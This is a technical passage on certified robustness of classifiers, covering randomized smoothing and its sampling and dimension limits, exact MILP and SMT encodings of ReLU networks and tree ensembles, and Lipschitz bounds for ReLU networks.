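The one-dimensional tree from the first section, "A if x ≤ 1, otherwise B", is a half-space. With σ = 0.5, it has p = 0.977 at x = 0, and A's share falls to 0.5 at x = 1. A different base classifier, which returns A only between −1.14 and 1.14, has the same p at x = 0, but A's share is still 0.61 at x = 1. The second classifier's smoothed version is therefore robust beyond distance 1, but a verifier given only p can't certify it beyond that distance, because the base classifier could be the half-space.

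Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from p alone. But the radius can be far too small for a particular base classifier. Suppose f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else, and σ = 1. At x = 0, A has probability 0.54, which gives a radius of 0.1. Moving the input away from 0 makes B less likely, so g returns A everywhere. So the method is incomplete even if p is known exactly.

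With more than two classes, a sharper formula uses the runner-up's probability q as well:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If σ = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.38. The simpler formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives 0.13 because it sets q to 1 − p, as if a single rival had all the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues use it in practice because they observed that one rival usually has most of that probability.

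### From samples to a radius

The verifier estimates p and derives the radius in four steps.

1. It runs f on a few noisy copies of x, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
2. It runs f on n new noisy copies, typically 100,000, and counts how many give the candidate class.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on p. This is the value of p at which a count at least this high would occur with probability α, the chosen error rate.
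4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the candidate and σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

The second step needs new samples because the most frequent class in a small batch may lead partly by chance, and reusing that batch to estimate p would overstate it. If the first step picks the wrong class, the bound will usually fall below one half and the verifier will abstain.

Suppose 977 of 1,000 copies agree for the smoothed tree, with α = 0.001. If p were 0.958, a count of 977 or more would occur in one run in a thousand, so the lower bound on p is 0.958. This gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87, and the exact radius is 1. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples in which nearly the same share of copies agree.

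| Samples | Agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius | Radius if every sample agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 977 | 0.958 | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 9,772 | 0.972 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 97,725 | 0.976 | 0.99 | 1.91 |

### The ceiling set by sampling

The last column gives the largest radius that sampling can certify. Even if all n samples agree, p may be slightly below 1. The lower bound on p is then α^(1/n), because with that value of p a unanimous result has probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.81σ. Sampling can certify no more than this even for a base classifier that returns A for every input, whose robust distance is infinite.

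The largest certifiable radius grows slowly with the number of samples. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and a million samples reach only 4.35σ. More noise increases the maximum radius in proportion, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show both effects of noise. The last four columns give certified accuracy at each l2 radius, with 100,000 samples per image.

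| σ | Ceiling | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

With σ = 0.25, the classifier certified a quarter of the images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0, which is above the largest radius it can certify.

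The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5 on each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has an l2 length of about 28. Clean training images contain nothing like this, so Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy copies.

Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 15 seconds for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. The method needs 100,000 forward passes per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz network, but the base classifier can be of any size and design. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet images. With the best σ for each radius, it certified 49 per cent of 500 sampled test images at radius 0.5, 37 per cent at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3.

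### What the error probability covers

The error rate α is the chance that the classifier returns the candidate class so often on a batch of random noise that the lower bound exceeds the true p. It applies to one run on one input.

An error rate of 0.001 allows an average of up to ten false certificates over 10,000 test images. With the correction Cohen and colleagues give for this, a reported certified accuracy of 61 per cent on those images means the true figure is at least 60.8 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Rerunning the verifier on one input and keeping the largest radius breaks the guarantee, because the chance that at least one bound is too high can reach 63 per cent over a thousand runs.

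The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier g, which deployed software can only approximate by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm classifies fewer noisy copies of the input than certification uses and returns the most frequent class, or abstains if the counts for the top two classes are too close. With probability at least 1 − α, it abstains or returns the same class as g. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but may be able to bring the probabilities of the top two classes so close that the software often abstains. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the software abstained on 12 per cent with 100 copies and on 1 per cent with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

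### Why the noise distribution fixes the norm

The density of Gaussian noise depends only on l2 distance from the centre, so the overlap between two noise clouds depends only on the l2 distance between their centres. This makes the certificate an l2 ball. Other kinds of noise give certificates in other norms. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived certificates for many distributions. For the l1 norm, they recommend uniform noise, which draws each coordinate evenly from between −λ and λ.

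The noisy copies then fill a cube. When an attacker shifts the input by v, the cube moves and leaves some of its old volume behind. A shift along one axis leaves behind a fraction |v₁|/(2λ), and a shift along several axes leaves behind at most the sum of such fractions, ‖v‖₁/(2λ). At worst, f returned A on everything the cube left behind and returns B on everything it newly covers. The probability of A can therefore fall by no more than ‖v‖₁/(2λ), and it stays above one half if

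‖v‖₁ < 2λ(p − ½).

For example, λ = 1 and p = 0.9 give an l1 radius of 0.8.

Yang and colleagues also proved that the best noise shape is a cube for l1 and a ball for l2, but their theorem covers only inputs where p is barely above one half. For such inputs, uniform noise gives an l1 radius 38 per cent larger than Gaussian noise of the same variance. Once p exceeds about 0.93, the Gaussian radius is larger.

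In their experiments, which used the best noise level for each radius, uniform noise clearly beat Gaussian noise and Laplace noise, an earlier choice, for the l1 norm. At an l1 radius of 2, uniform noise certified 42 per cent of ImageNet images and 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 26 and 16 per cent for Laplace noise. For the l2 norm, none of the alternatives they tried did better than Gaussian noise.

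### The l∞ norm in high dimension

Noise drawn from a cube is a poor defence against l∞ attacks, which can shift every coordinate at once. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that with d coordinates, such noise can never certify an l∞ radius of 2λ/d or more. For a CIFAR-10 image, that limit is 0.00065λ.

Gaussian noise does better. In d dimensions, a box of half-width r fits inside an l2 ball of radius r√d, so an l2 radius of R also certifies an l∞ radius of R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 1 gives an l∞ radius of 0.018, or 4.6 of the 255 steps in a colour value. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, the same l2 radius gives two thirds of a step.

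Three papers from 2020 study whether another kind of noise could avoid the factor of √d. Kumar and colleagues consider noise that is independent in each coordinate, with the same symmetric distribution and variance σ². Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise changes that sum by about σ√d, because the independent noise values partly cancel. An attacker who raises every coordinate by r changes the sum by rd, so raising each by about σ/√d is enough to flip the class. For two classes and p = 0.99, no noise of this kind can certify more than about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies.

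Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require only that the noise protect every base classifier at a given ℓ∞ radius whenever the leading class is ahead by a given amount. The noise variance in at least 99 per cent of the coordinates must then grow in proportion to d. They argue that such noise will overwhelm the image as d grows, because pixel values have a fixed range.

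Yang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence because it limits the noise rather than the classifier's accuracy. Their own theorem allows the noise to differ between inputs, but requires that for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier can still tell their noisy copies apart to a fixed degree. Under that condition, a certificate based only on p cannot exceed an l∞ radius proportional to 1/√d, and the l1 and l2 radii cannot grow with d. The theorem is for two classes, but it also covers current multi-class methods, which treat the top two classes separately.

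None of this proves that larger images are harder to protect. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels wide by averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much noise. Its l2 radius can then be four times as large, but √d is also four times as large, so the l∞ radius stays the same. Yang and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because its condition includes pairs of inputs that differ in a single pixel, and a classifier of photographs does not need to tell those apart.

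In practice, the extra noise has not offset the increase in dimension. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that p is almost the same across datasets of different sizes, so l2 radii stay roughly constant and l∞ radii shrink as the dimension grows.

### Attempts to get round the limit

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that using more noise for inputs that can tolerate it also fails in high dimension. The length of Gaussian noise is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. On CIFAR-10, noise levels 5 per cent apart therefore produce lengths about four standard deviations apart. A worst-case base classifier could give different answers at different noise levels based on the length alone, so the verifier can allow only very small differences in noise level between neighbouring inputs. The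 paper also proves that, for the same σ and p at an input, varying the noise elsewhere never gives a larger radius than keeping it constant.

These limits assume that the verifier knows only p about the base classifier, so a method can also avoid them by learning more. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that collects many statistics about the base classifier, but it ran 100 times slower than methods that use only p.

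Li, Zhang and colleagues' double sampling adds one more probability, measured under a second noise distribution, which can be the original noise restricted to an inner ball around the input. Suppose the inner ball contains half of the noise, and the base classifier returns A on 97.7 per cent of the full noise but on all of the noise in the ball. In high dimension, a half-space with p = 0.977 would return B on about 2 per cent of the noise in the ball too, so the second measurement rules it out. The remaining worst case is less harmful, so the verifier can certify a larger radius.

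If the base classifier returns A everywhere in such an inner ball, and the noise varies more in length than Gaussian noise does, the method certifies an l2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. The corresponding l∞ radius is 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as d grows. The formula gives an l2 radius of 7.8σ for an ImageNet-sized image, twice the maximum for ordinary sampling, but only 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10-sized image.

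Sampling is again a limitation, because no finite number of samples can show that a probability is exactly 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues find that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth with √d. They tested the method with 100,000 samples per image, split evenly between the two distributions. The table gives certified accuracies for two ways of training the base classifier, one with added noise only and one that also encourages consistent answers across noisy copies. In each cell, the first figure uses p alone and the second uses double sampling.

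| Dataset | Training | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 41.3% → 42.7% | 18.9% → 20.6% | 4.1% → 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 50.9% → 52.5% | 32.3% → 35.2% | 13.8% → 15.3% |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 47.0% → 48.4% | 33.2% → 35.3% | 13.7% → 18.7% |
| ImageNet | Consistency | 49.8% → 52.4% | 36.8% → 39.3% | 19.1% → 22.6% |

Double sampling helped in every case, but on CIFAR-10 changing the training helped much more. The comparison also used only the special noise. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with the best training methods of the time did as well or slightly better without double sampling.

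*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a short review, found plenty of theory about the dimension limit but little work on overcoming it. Besides double sampling, it covers methods that first reduce the number of dimensions, assuming that realistic inputs occupy only a small part of the input space. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a 2021 bound on the l2 radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. The radius is less than 5/√d times the length that the noise stays within with probability about p. For Gaussian noise that length is close to σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any dimension.

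### How the results compare with Lipschitz networks

Smoothing does better than Lipschitz networks at large l2 radii on large images. On ImageNet at radius 1, the 2019 smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 37 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt's certificate has no sampling error.

The order is reversed for the l∞ norm. Guaranteeing an l∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and the best classifier in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests certified 18.7 per cent of images at 1.75. SortNet, in results from the same year, certified 40.4 per cent at an l∞ radius of 8/255.

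*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to speed up certification by replacing part of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the input, calculates how the noise spreads through that function, and fits a formula for the resulting class probabilities. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. The method is less general than standard smoothing because it needs a base classifier with useful gradients, which a decision tree lacks.

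## Trees and ReLU networks in one exact encoding

A ReLU network is a linear formula once we fix the state of every unit, and a tree ensemble is a constant once we fix the leaf that the input reaches in every tree. A solver that can make these choices and handle the remaining linear problem can therefore verify either kind of model exactly, or a system that contains both, which makes it a unified verifier in the sense that one encoding covers both kinds.

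### The constraints side by side

In the MILP for a ReLU unit, a variable a is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A tree needs a similar variable δ for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, part of the documentation for a commercial MILP solver, lists the constraints:

- The δ variables of one tree add up to 1.
- If δ = 1, then xᵢ ≤ θ for every test xᵢ ≤ θ that holds on the path to the leaf.
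- If δ = 1, then xᵢ > θ for every test that fails on the path.

The tree's output is the sum of its leaf values, each multiplied by its δ. The encoding of an ensemble repeats the constraints for every tree, using the same x, and adds up the outputs.

The "if" constraints become linear when the range of xᵢ is known. If xᵢ lies between L and U, the second constraint is equivalent to xᵢ ≤ θ + (U − θ)(1 − δ), which requires xᵢ ≤ θ when δ = 1 and only xᵢ ≤ U, which already holds, when δ = 0. The ReLU constraint z ≤ u·a works the same way.

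| | ReLU unit | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number variables | One for each unstable unit | One for each leaf |
| Output once they are fixed | 0 or y | The value of one leaf |
| Condition on the input | y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0 | An interval for each coordinate tested |

### A network that feeds a tree

Suppose a small network computes two features, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), from inputs x1 and x2 that each lie between −1 and 1. A tree then returns class B if both features are above 1.2, and class A otherwise. At the origin both features are 0, so the class is A.

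Each feature ranges from 0 to 2 on this box. If a network verifier passed only those ranges to a tree verifier, the B leaf would seem reachable. In the joint problem, the first unit contributes

z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ x1 + x2, z1 ≤ 2a1, z1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1),

and the other unit contributes the same with z2, x1 − x2 and a2. The tree contributes δ1 + δ2 + δ3 = 1 and the following:

| Leaf variable | Class | Constraints |
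|---|---|---|
| δ1 | A | z1 ≤ 2 − 0.8δ1 |
| δ2 | A | z1 ≥ 1.2δ2, z2 ≤ 2 − 0.8δ2 |
| δ3 | B | z1 ≥ 1.2δ3, z2 ≥ 1.2δ3 |

A counterexample would need δ3 = 1, so both features would be at least 1.2. Then z1 ≤ 2a1 forces a1 = 1, and a2 = 1 for the same reason. With both units on, z1 + z2 = 2x1. This sum would have to be at least 2.4, but x1 ≤ 1 limits it to 2, so no counterexample exists and the pipeline is robust on the box. The choice of leaf determined the states of both ReLU units, a deduction that is possible only because one problem contains both models.

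We can write the same pipeline for an SMT solver as nested conditions. Each feature is "if y > 0 then y, else 0", and the tree is "if z1 ≤ 1.2 then A, else if z2 ≤ 1.2 then A, else B". The solver then searches the box for an input that gives B and reports that none exists.

### Why a common language exists

Both robustness problems are in NP, meaning that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. For a tree ensemble, one can run the model on it. Deciding whether a set of MILP constraints has a solution is NP-complete, and by definition every problem in NP can be translated into an NP-complete one with at most polynomial growth in size. An exact MILP encoding of both models therefore had to exist, and the leaf constraints are an unusually short and direct one.

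Both robustness problems are NP-complete, so we can translate each into the other. Given any tree ensemble and input box, we can construct a ReLU network and an input box for it such that the network has a counterexample exactly when the ensemble does. The translation preserves only whether a counterexample exists, so the network need not compute the ensemble's outputs. The new problem may also take much longer to solve than the original.

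### Tools that write the constraints

Several packages generate these constraints from a trained model. They are designed mainly for optimisation, such as choosing a car's features to maximise predicted sales.

*OMLT* (Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues, 2022) describes a package that turns networks and boosted trees into blocks of constraints for Pyomo, a modelling language that works with many solvers. A user can switch between encodings by changing at most one line of code. For one ReLU network, the encodings had 248, 308 and 428 constraints. *PySCIPOPT-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar package for SCIP, an open-source solver. Gurobi's own package is gurobi-machinelearning.

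| Package | Networks | Trees | Robustness example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMLT 1.0 | Fully connected and convolutional, with ReLU or smooth activations | Boosted trees | Digit classifiers, networks only |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | Feed-forward, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh | Single trees, forests and boosted trees | Digit classifier, network only |
| gurobi-machinelearning | Sequential, with ReLU only | Single trees, forests and boosted trees | Digit classifier, network only |

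PySCIPOpt-ML's *Supported ML Models* lists classifiers for all these kinds of model, while Gurobi's *Supported Regression models* lists mainly models that output a number. The difference matters little for robustness, because verification requires only the class scores. In either package, a user can build a pipeline like the one above by using the network's output variables as the tree's inputs.

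Turner and colleagues measured how large a model SCIP could handle within 30 minutes. They used networks with 16 units per hidden layer and boosted trees of depth 5, and added layers or trees one at a time, up to 15. Most of their problems contain several copies of the model, for example one for each of 50 water samples. The table gives the largest size solved for five problems. A zero means even the smallest model took more than 30 minutes.

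| Problem | Copies of the model | Hidden layers, standard encoding | Hidden layers, alternative encoding | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial digit | 1 | 6 | 6 | Not tested |
| Car design | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 or more |
| Water treatment | 50 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Wine blending | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| City planning | 25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the adversarial digit is a robustness problem. SCIP searches within a given l1 distance of a 256-pixel digit for the image that maximizes a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. Six layers of 16 units contain 96 ReLUs, far fewer than dedicated verifiers handle. The tree results provide little evidence about robustness, since they come from other tasks and mostly involve many copies of the ensemble. Chen and colleagues used a MILP written for trees to run exact tests on up to 300 trees, with a single copy of the ensemble.

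Gurobi's *Adversarial Machine Learning* applies the method to a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 units. The solver maximises the score for "9" minus the score for "4" over images within l1 distance 5 of a handwritten 4. The first linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 2,456. After 1.92 seconds, the solver found an image that scored 9.4 higher as a "9" than as a "4", which was enough to stop. The upper bound was then still 488. If the classifier had been robust, the solver would have had to lower that bound to zero to prove it.

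Each package therefore includes a robustness example for a network, but none for a tree or a combination of the two. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated verifiers such as β-CROWN could also handle their digit examples. They see more use for OMLT in related problems that they think those verifiers cannot address, such as finding the smallest input change that alters the class.

### Thresholds and rounding

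A MILP can require xᵢ ≥ θ but not xᵢ > θ. Gurobi's package therefore uses xᵢ ≥ θ + ε, where ε is zero by default. With ε = 0, an input exactly on a threshold can take either branch. The solver may then report a false counterexample, but running the tree on it will show that it is false. The solver cannot miss a real counterexample, except through its own rounding errors.

A positive ε is more dangerous in verification because it removes every input between θ and θ + ε, including any counterexample there. The solver could then "prove" that a non-robust input is robust. An ε below the solver's tolerance, normally one millionth, has no effect.

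Tolerances can also affect ReLU units. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the only known bounds on a unit's sum are minus and plus one billion. The solver accepts a = 0.000001 as zero, but the constraint z ≤ u·a then allows an output of up to 1,000 from a unit that should output 0. They say such errors are uncommon in practice. Their alternative encoding needs no bounds. It sets z = y + s, where z and s are both at least zero and only one of them can be non-zero. The linear relaxation omits this last rule, so the solver has to enforce it by branching.

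### Boosted trees in an SMT solver

SMT solvers accept strict inequalities and calculate exactly. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, used the SMT solver Z3 to check boosted trees that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The model has four inputs, 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. The model runs in 32-bit arithmetic, so Kumar rounded the thresholds and inputs to match, then tested every counterexample on the original model.

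One rule was that the model should not predict sliding when shaking is weak and the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face, such as a river bank, that the ground could move towards. Z3 found a violation in 0.19 seconds. A grid search over 1.6 billion inputs took 184 seconds and found none, because the violations lay in a strip 5 metres wide.

Another rule was that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Z3 needed 480 seconds to prove this for a model trained to obey it, because the query compares two inputs and so contains the whole ensemble twice. Checking the trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, neither does their sum. (The converse is false, so this shortcut can fail on an ensemble that does obey the rule.)

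These rules cover the whole range of inputs, and Kumar did not test local robustness. Z3 could check it with the same encoding if each coordinate were limited to a small interval around the test input. Queries may take longer on models with more inputs. The ensemble's 2,280 tests on four coordinates divide the input space into at most about 10¹¹ boxes, and every extra coordinate can multiply that number. Kumar expects larger models to need simplification. The number of terms also affects the speed, since one query on a different kind of additive model, with about ten times as many terms, took 22 minutes.

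### What a general solver loses

A dedicated tree verifier compares the boxes of different leaves directly. A MILP solver starts from a linear relaxation that allows fractional leaf variables, and this hides which leaves overlap.

The earlier two-tree example shows the effect. The input x1 lies between −1 and 1. T1 returns 2 if x1 ≤ 0.5 and −1 otherwise, and T2 returns −1 if x1 ≤ −0.5 and 2 otherwise. Let s1 be 1 if x1 > 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let s2 be 1 if x1 ≤ −0.5 and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's output is then 4 − 3s1 − 3s2. Its true minimum is 1, because s1 and s2 cannot both be 1.

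The tightest sloping line above s1 rises from 0 at x1 = −1 to 1 at x1 = 0.5, so s1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/1.5. By symmetry, s2 ≤ (1 − x1)/1.5. Substituting both gives

4 − 3s1 − 3s2 ≥ 4 − 2(x1 + 1) − 2(1 − x1) = 0.

This is better than the −2 from adding the trees' worst outputs, but still inconclusive. The constraints on the leaf variables give the same bound, so the solver has to branch. If s1 = 0, the output is at least 1. If s1 = 1, then x1 ≥ 0.5 and s2 is at most 1/3. Since s2 must be a whole number, it is 0, and the output is again 1.

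An encoding designed for trees can avoid this branching. Kantchelian and colleagues use one variable for each distinct threshold and share it among all the trees. Let p1 be 1 if x1 ≤ −0.5 and p2 be 1 if x1 ≤ 0.5. Any input with x1 ≤ −0.5 also has x1 ≤ 0.5, so they add the constraint p1 ≤ p2. The output is 1 + 3(p2 − p1), so this constraint keeps it at least 1 even if the variables take fractional values.

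Their MILP needs no variables for the input coordinates, because the thresholds determine both the output and the distance. When a network feeds the tree, the solver must keep the tree's inputs as variables and link each threshold to them. The ordering constraints remain valid but relate only thresholds on the same coordinate. Even for trees alone, this MILP's relaxation can be very loose, as it was on HIGGS.

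*Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) proposes an encoding whose relaxation is exact for a single tree. The relaxation is generally not exact for an ensemble or when the problem has additional constraints, and putting a network in front of the tree adds many constraints. ReLU networks face a similar limit, called the convex relaxation barrier.

The clique method cannot simply replace the solver in a mixed pipeline, because pairwise overlap between boxes no longer guarantees a common point that some input can reach. In the example with two features, some inputs give z1 > 1.2 and others give z2 > 1.2, and the two conditions overlap as boxes in feature space. But no input satisfies both, because the features the network can produce do not fill a box.

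A general solver also loses the speed of bound propagation on graphics processors, since it usually solves a linear program for each case. Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit for MILP at a few thousand ReLU units, and gamma-opt, which publishes another package of this kind, puts it at hundreds of neurons. But Vidal and Ferry report that SDP-CROWN scales to tens of thousands of neurons.

Bound propagation could treat a threshold as another nonlinear operation, using lines like those above, but splitting the input box would help less than it does for ReLU. If a ReLU unit's sum lies between −w and w, the triangle's upper line is at most w/2 above the ReLU, so the error shrinks with the box. At a threshold, the upper and lower lines stay a full jump apart however small the box is, so the verifier has to split exactly at the threshold, as a tree verifier does.

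### Turning a tree into a network

A ReLU network cannot equal a tree that has a jump, because the network's output is continuous. The two may still assign the same classes, as in the example with one boundary at 1, but not always. Suppose a tree returns B for 0.501 < x ≤ 0.509 and A for every other x, and a network's score is positive for A and negative for B. The class is A at 0.501 and B just above it, so a continuous score must be zero at 0.501. The class is B at 0.509 and A just above it, so the score must be zero there too. No single rule for classifying a score of zero can match the tree at both points.

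A network can be a safe substitute if its margin is never higher than the tree's. For T1, we can replace the jump with a ramp of width w that ends at the threshold:

2 − (3/w) × [ReLU(x1 − 0.5 + w) − ReLU(x1 − 0.5)].

This equals 2 up to 0.5 − w, falls to −1 at 0.5 and stays there, so it is never above T1. For T2, which jumps upwards, the ramp starts at the threshold. If the sum of the two networks is positive everywhere on the box, so is the sum of the trees. In this example, the minimum is still 1 for any w up to 0.5 because the ramps do not overlap.

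A counterexample for the network may lie on a ramp and not be a counterexample for the tree. Narrower ramps make this less likely, but they require larger weights, which magnify rounding errors. Each threshold also adds two ReLU units, and trees with more than one test per path need extra units to combine the tests.

Hummingbird, an open-source compiler from Microsoft, converts a tree exactly into tensor operations, the array calculations that neural-network software runs on graphics processors. One of its methods evaluates every test in the tree at once. For the earlier tree, with tests x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 6.5 and x2 ≤ 5, let t1, t2 and t3 each be 1 if the corresponding test holds and 0 if it fails. A matrix multiplication then computes one sum for each leaf, and the input reaches the leaf whose sum equals that leaf's target value.

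| Leaf | Sum | Target | Sum for the input (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 6.5 | t1 + t2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 6.5 | t1 − t2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 > 3, x2 ≤ 5 | t3 − t1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 > 3, x2 > 5 | −t1 − t3 | 0 | −2 |

The compiled tree runs quickly on a graphics processor, and Hummingbird can export it to ONNX, the file format that network verifiers read. But the exported tree still contains the threshold comparisons and the equality tests that follow them, so it is not a ReLU network. A verifier can accept the file only if it can bound both operations.

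Even then, the bounds may be loose. Suppose x2 stays at 4 and x1 varies from 1 to 4. The tests t2 and t3 always hold, but t1 can be 0 or 1. Interval bounds give a sum between 1 and 2 for the top leaf and between 0 and 1 for the third, so either sum may or may not equal its target. The intervals therefore allow an input to reach both leaves or neither. The MILP rules this out by requiring each tree's leaf variables to add up to 1.

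## Lipschitz bounds applied to ReLU networks and to trees

A Lipschitz certificate divides the margin at the test input by a bound on how fast the scores can change, so it works on any model with such a bound, even one not designed as a Lipschitz network. Every ReLU network has a bound, though finding a small one can be very hard. The method doesn't work on decision trees, which have no such bound because their scores jump.

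### The exact constant of a ReLU network

A ReLU network multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant on each of its linear pieces. The spectral norm of that matrix is the maximum rate at which the scores can change on that piece, in the l2 norm. The network has finitely many pieces, so its Lipschitz constant is finite and equals the largest of these norms.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Their proof uses a network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units, so each unit that is on contributes its weight vector to the slope. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs somewhere in the input space, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some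 of the weight vectors. For example, with the vectors (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the first alone has length 2, but the two together give (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Because adding a vector can shorten the sum, the best selection is hard to find when there are many vectors.

A sound certificate needs only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but computing one that is guaranteed to be close is also intractable. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, for the l1 and l∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^0.99 for every ReLU network with d inputs. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

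Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with two hidden layers within any factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). When a network g is zero at the origin, its output can be passed through one more ReLU to form a new network. If g is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An estimate that is correct within some factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would settle whether g is ever positive, which is itself NP-hard.

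These results are about worst-case networks and a calculation that a verifier does once per network, whereas a complete ReLU verifier may need a hard search for every test input.

### When multiplying the layer norms works

The quick upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. It is exact for the two-unit network used earlier,

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of √2. The output weights (−1, −1) also have norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2. The margin at the origin is 2.5, and dividing it by the bound gives a certified l2 radius of 1.25. This is the true robust distance, because f falls to zero at (1.25, 0).

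The product of the layer norms can also be too large to be useful. A network can copy a number x by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each of this block's two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A chain of k blocks has a product of 2ᵏ but a true constant of 1, so with ten blocks the certified radius is 1,024 times smaller than it would be with the true constant. Merging the linear layers where two blocks meet does not help, since the merged layer has norm 2. The product is too large because it allows for both units of a block being on at once, but x and −x cannot both be positive.

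Scaman and Virmaux measured the error on trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search for the steepest slope comes close to the true constant. The table also includes SeqLip, their refinement of the product. For each hidden layer separately, SeqLip finds the on/off states that let the most signal pass between the weight matrices on either side.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
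|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLUs, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. This condition is easy to meet in the two-unit network, because the first layer stretches every direction equally. In trained networks the directions usually differ, and the error multiplies with depth. If the directions were random and each layer stretched one direction far more than the rest, SeqLip would improve the bound by a factor of about π for each hidden layer. It would not help with the copying blocks, because, like the product, it allows both units to be on.

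For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and SeqLip's estimate was 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux could not tell how close either figure was to the true Lipschitz constant.

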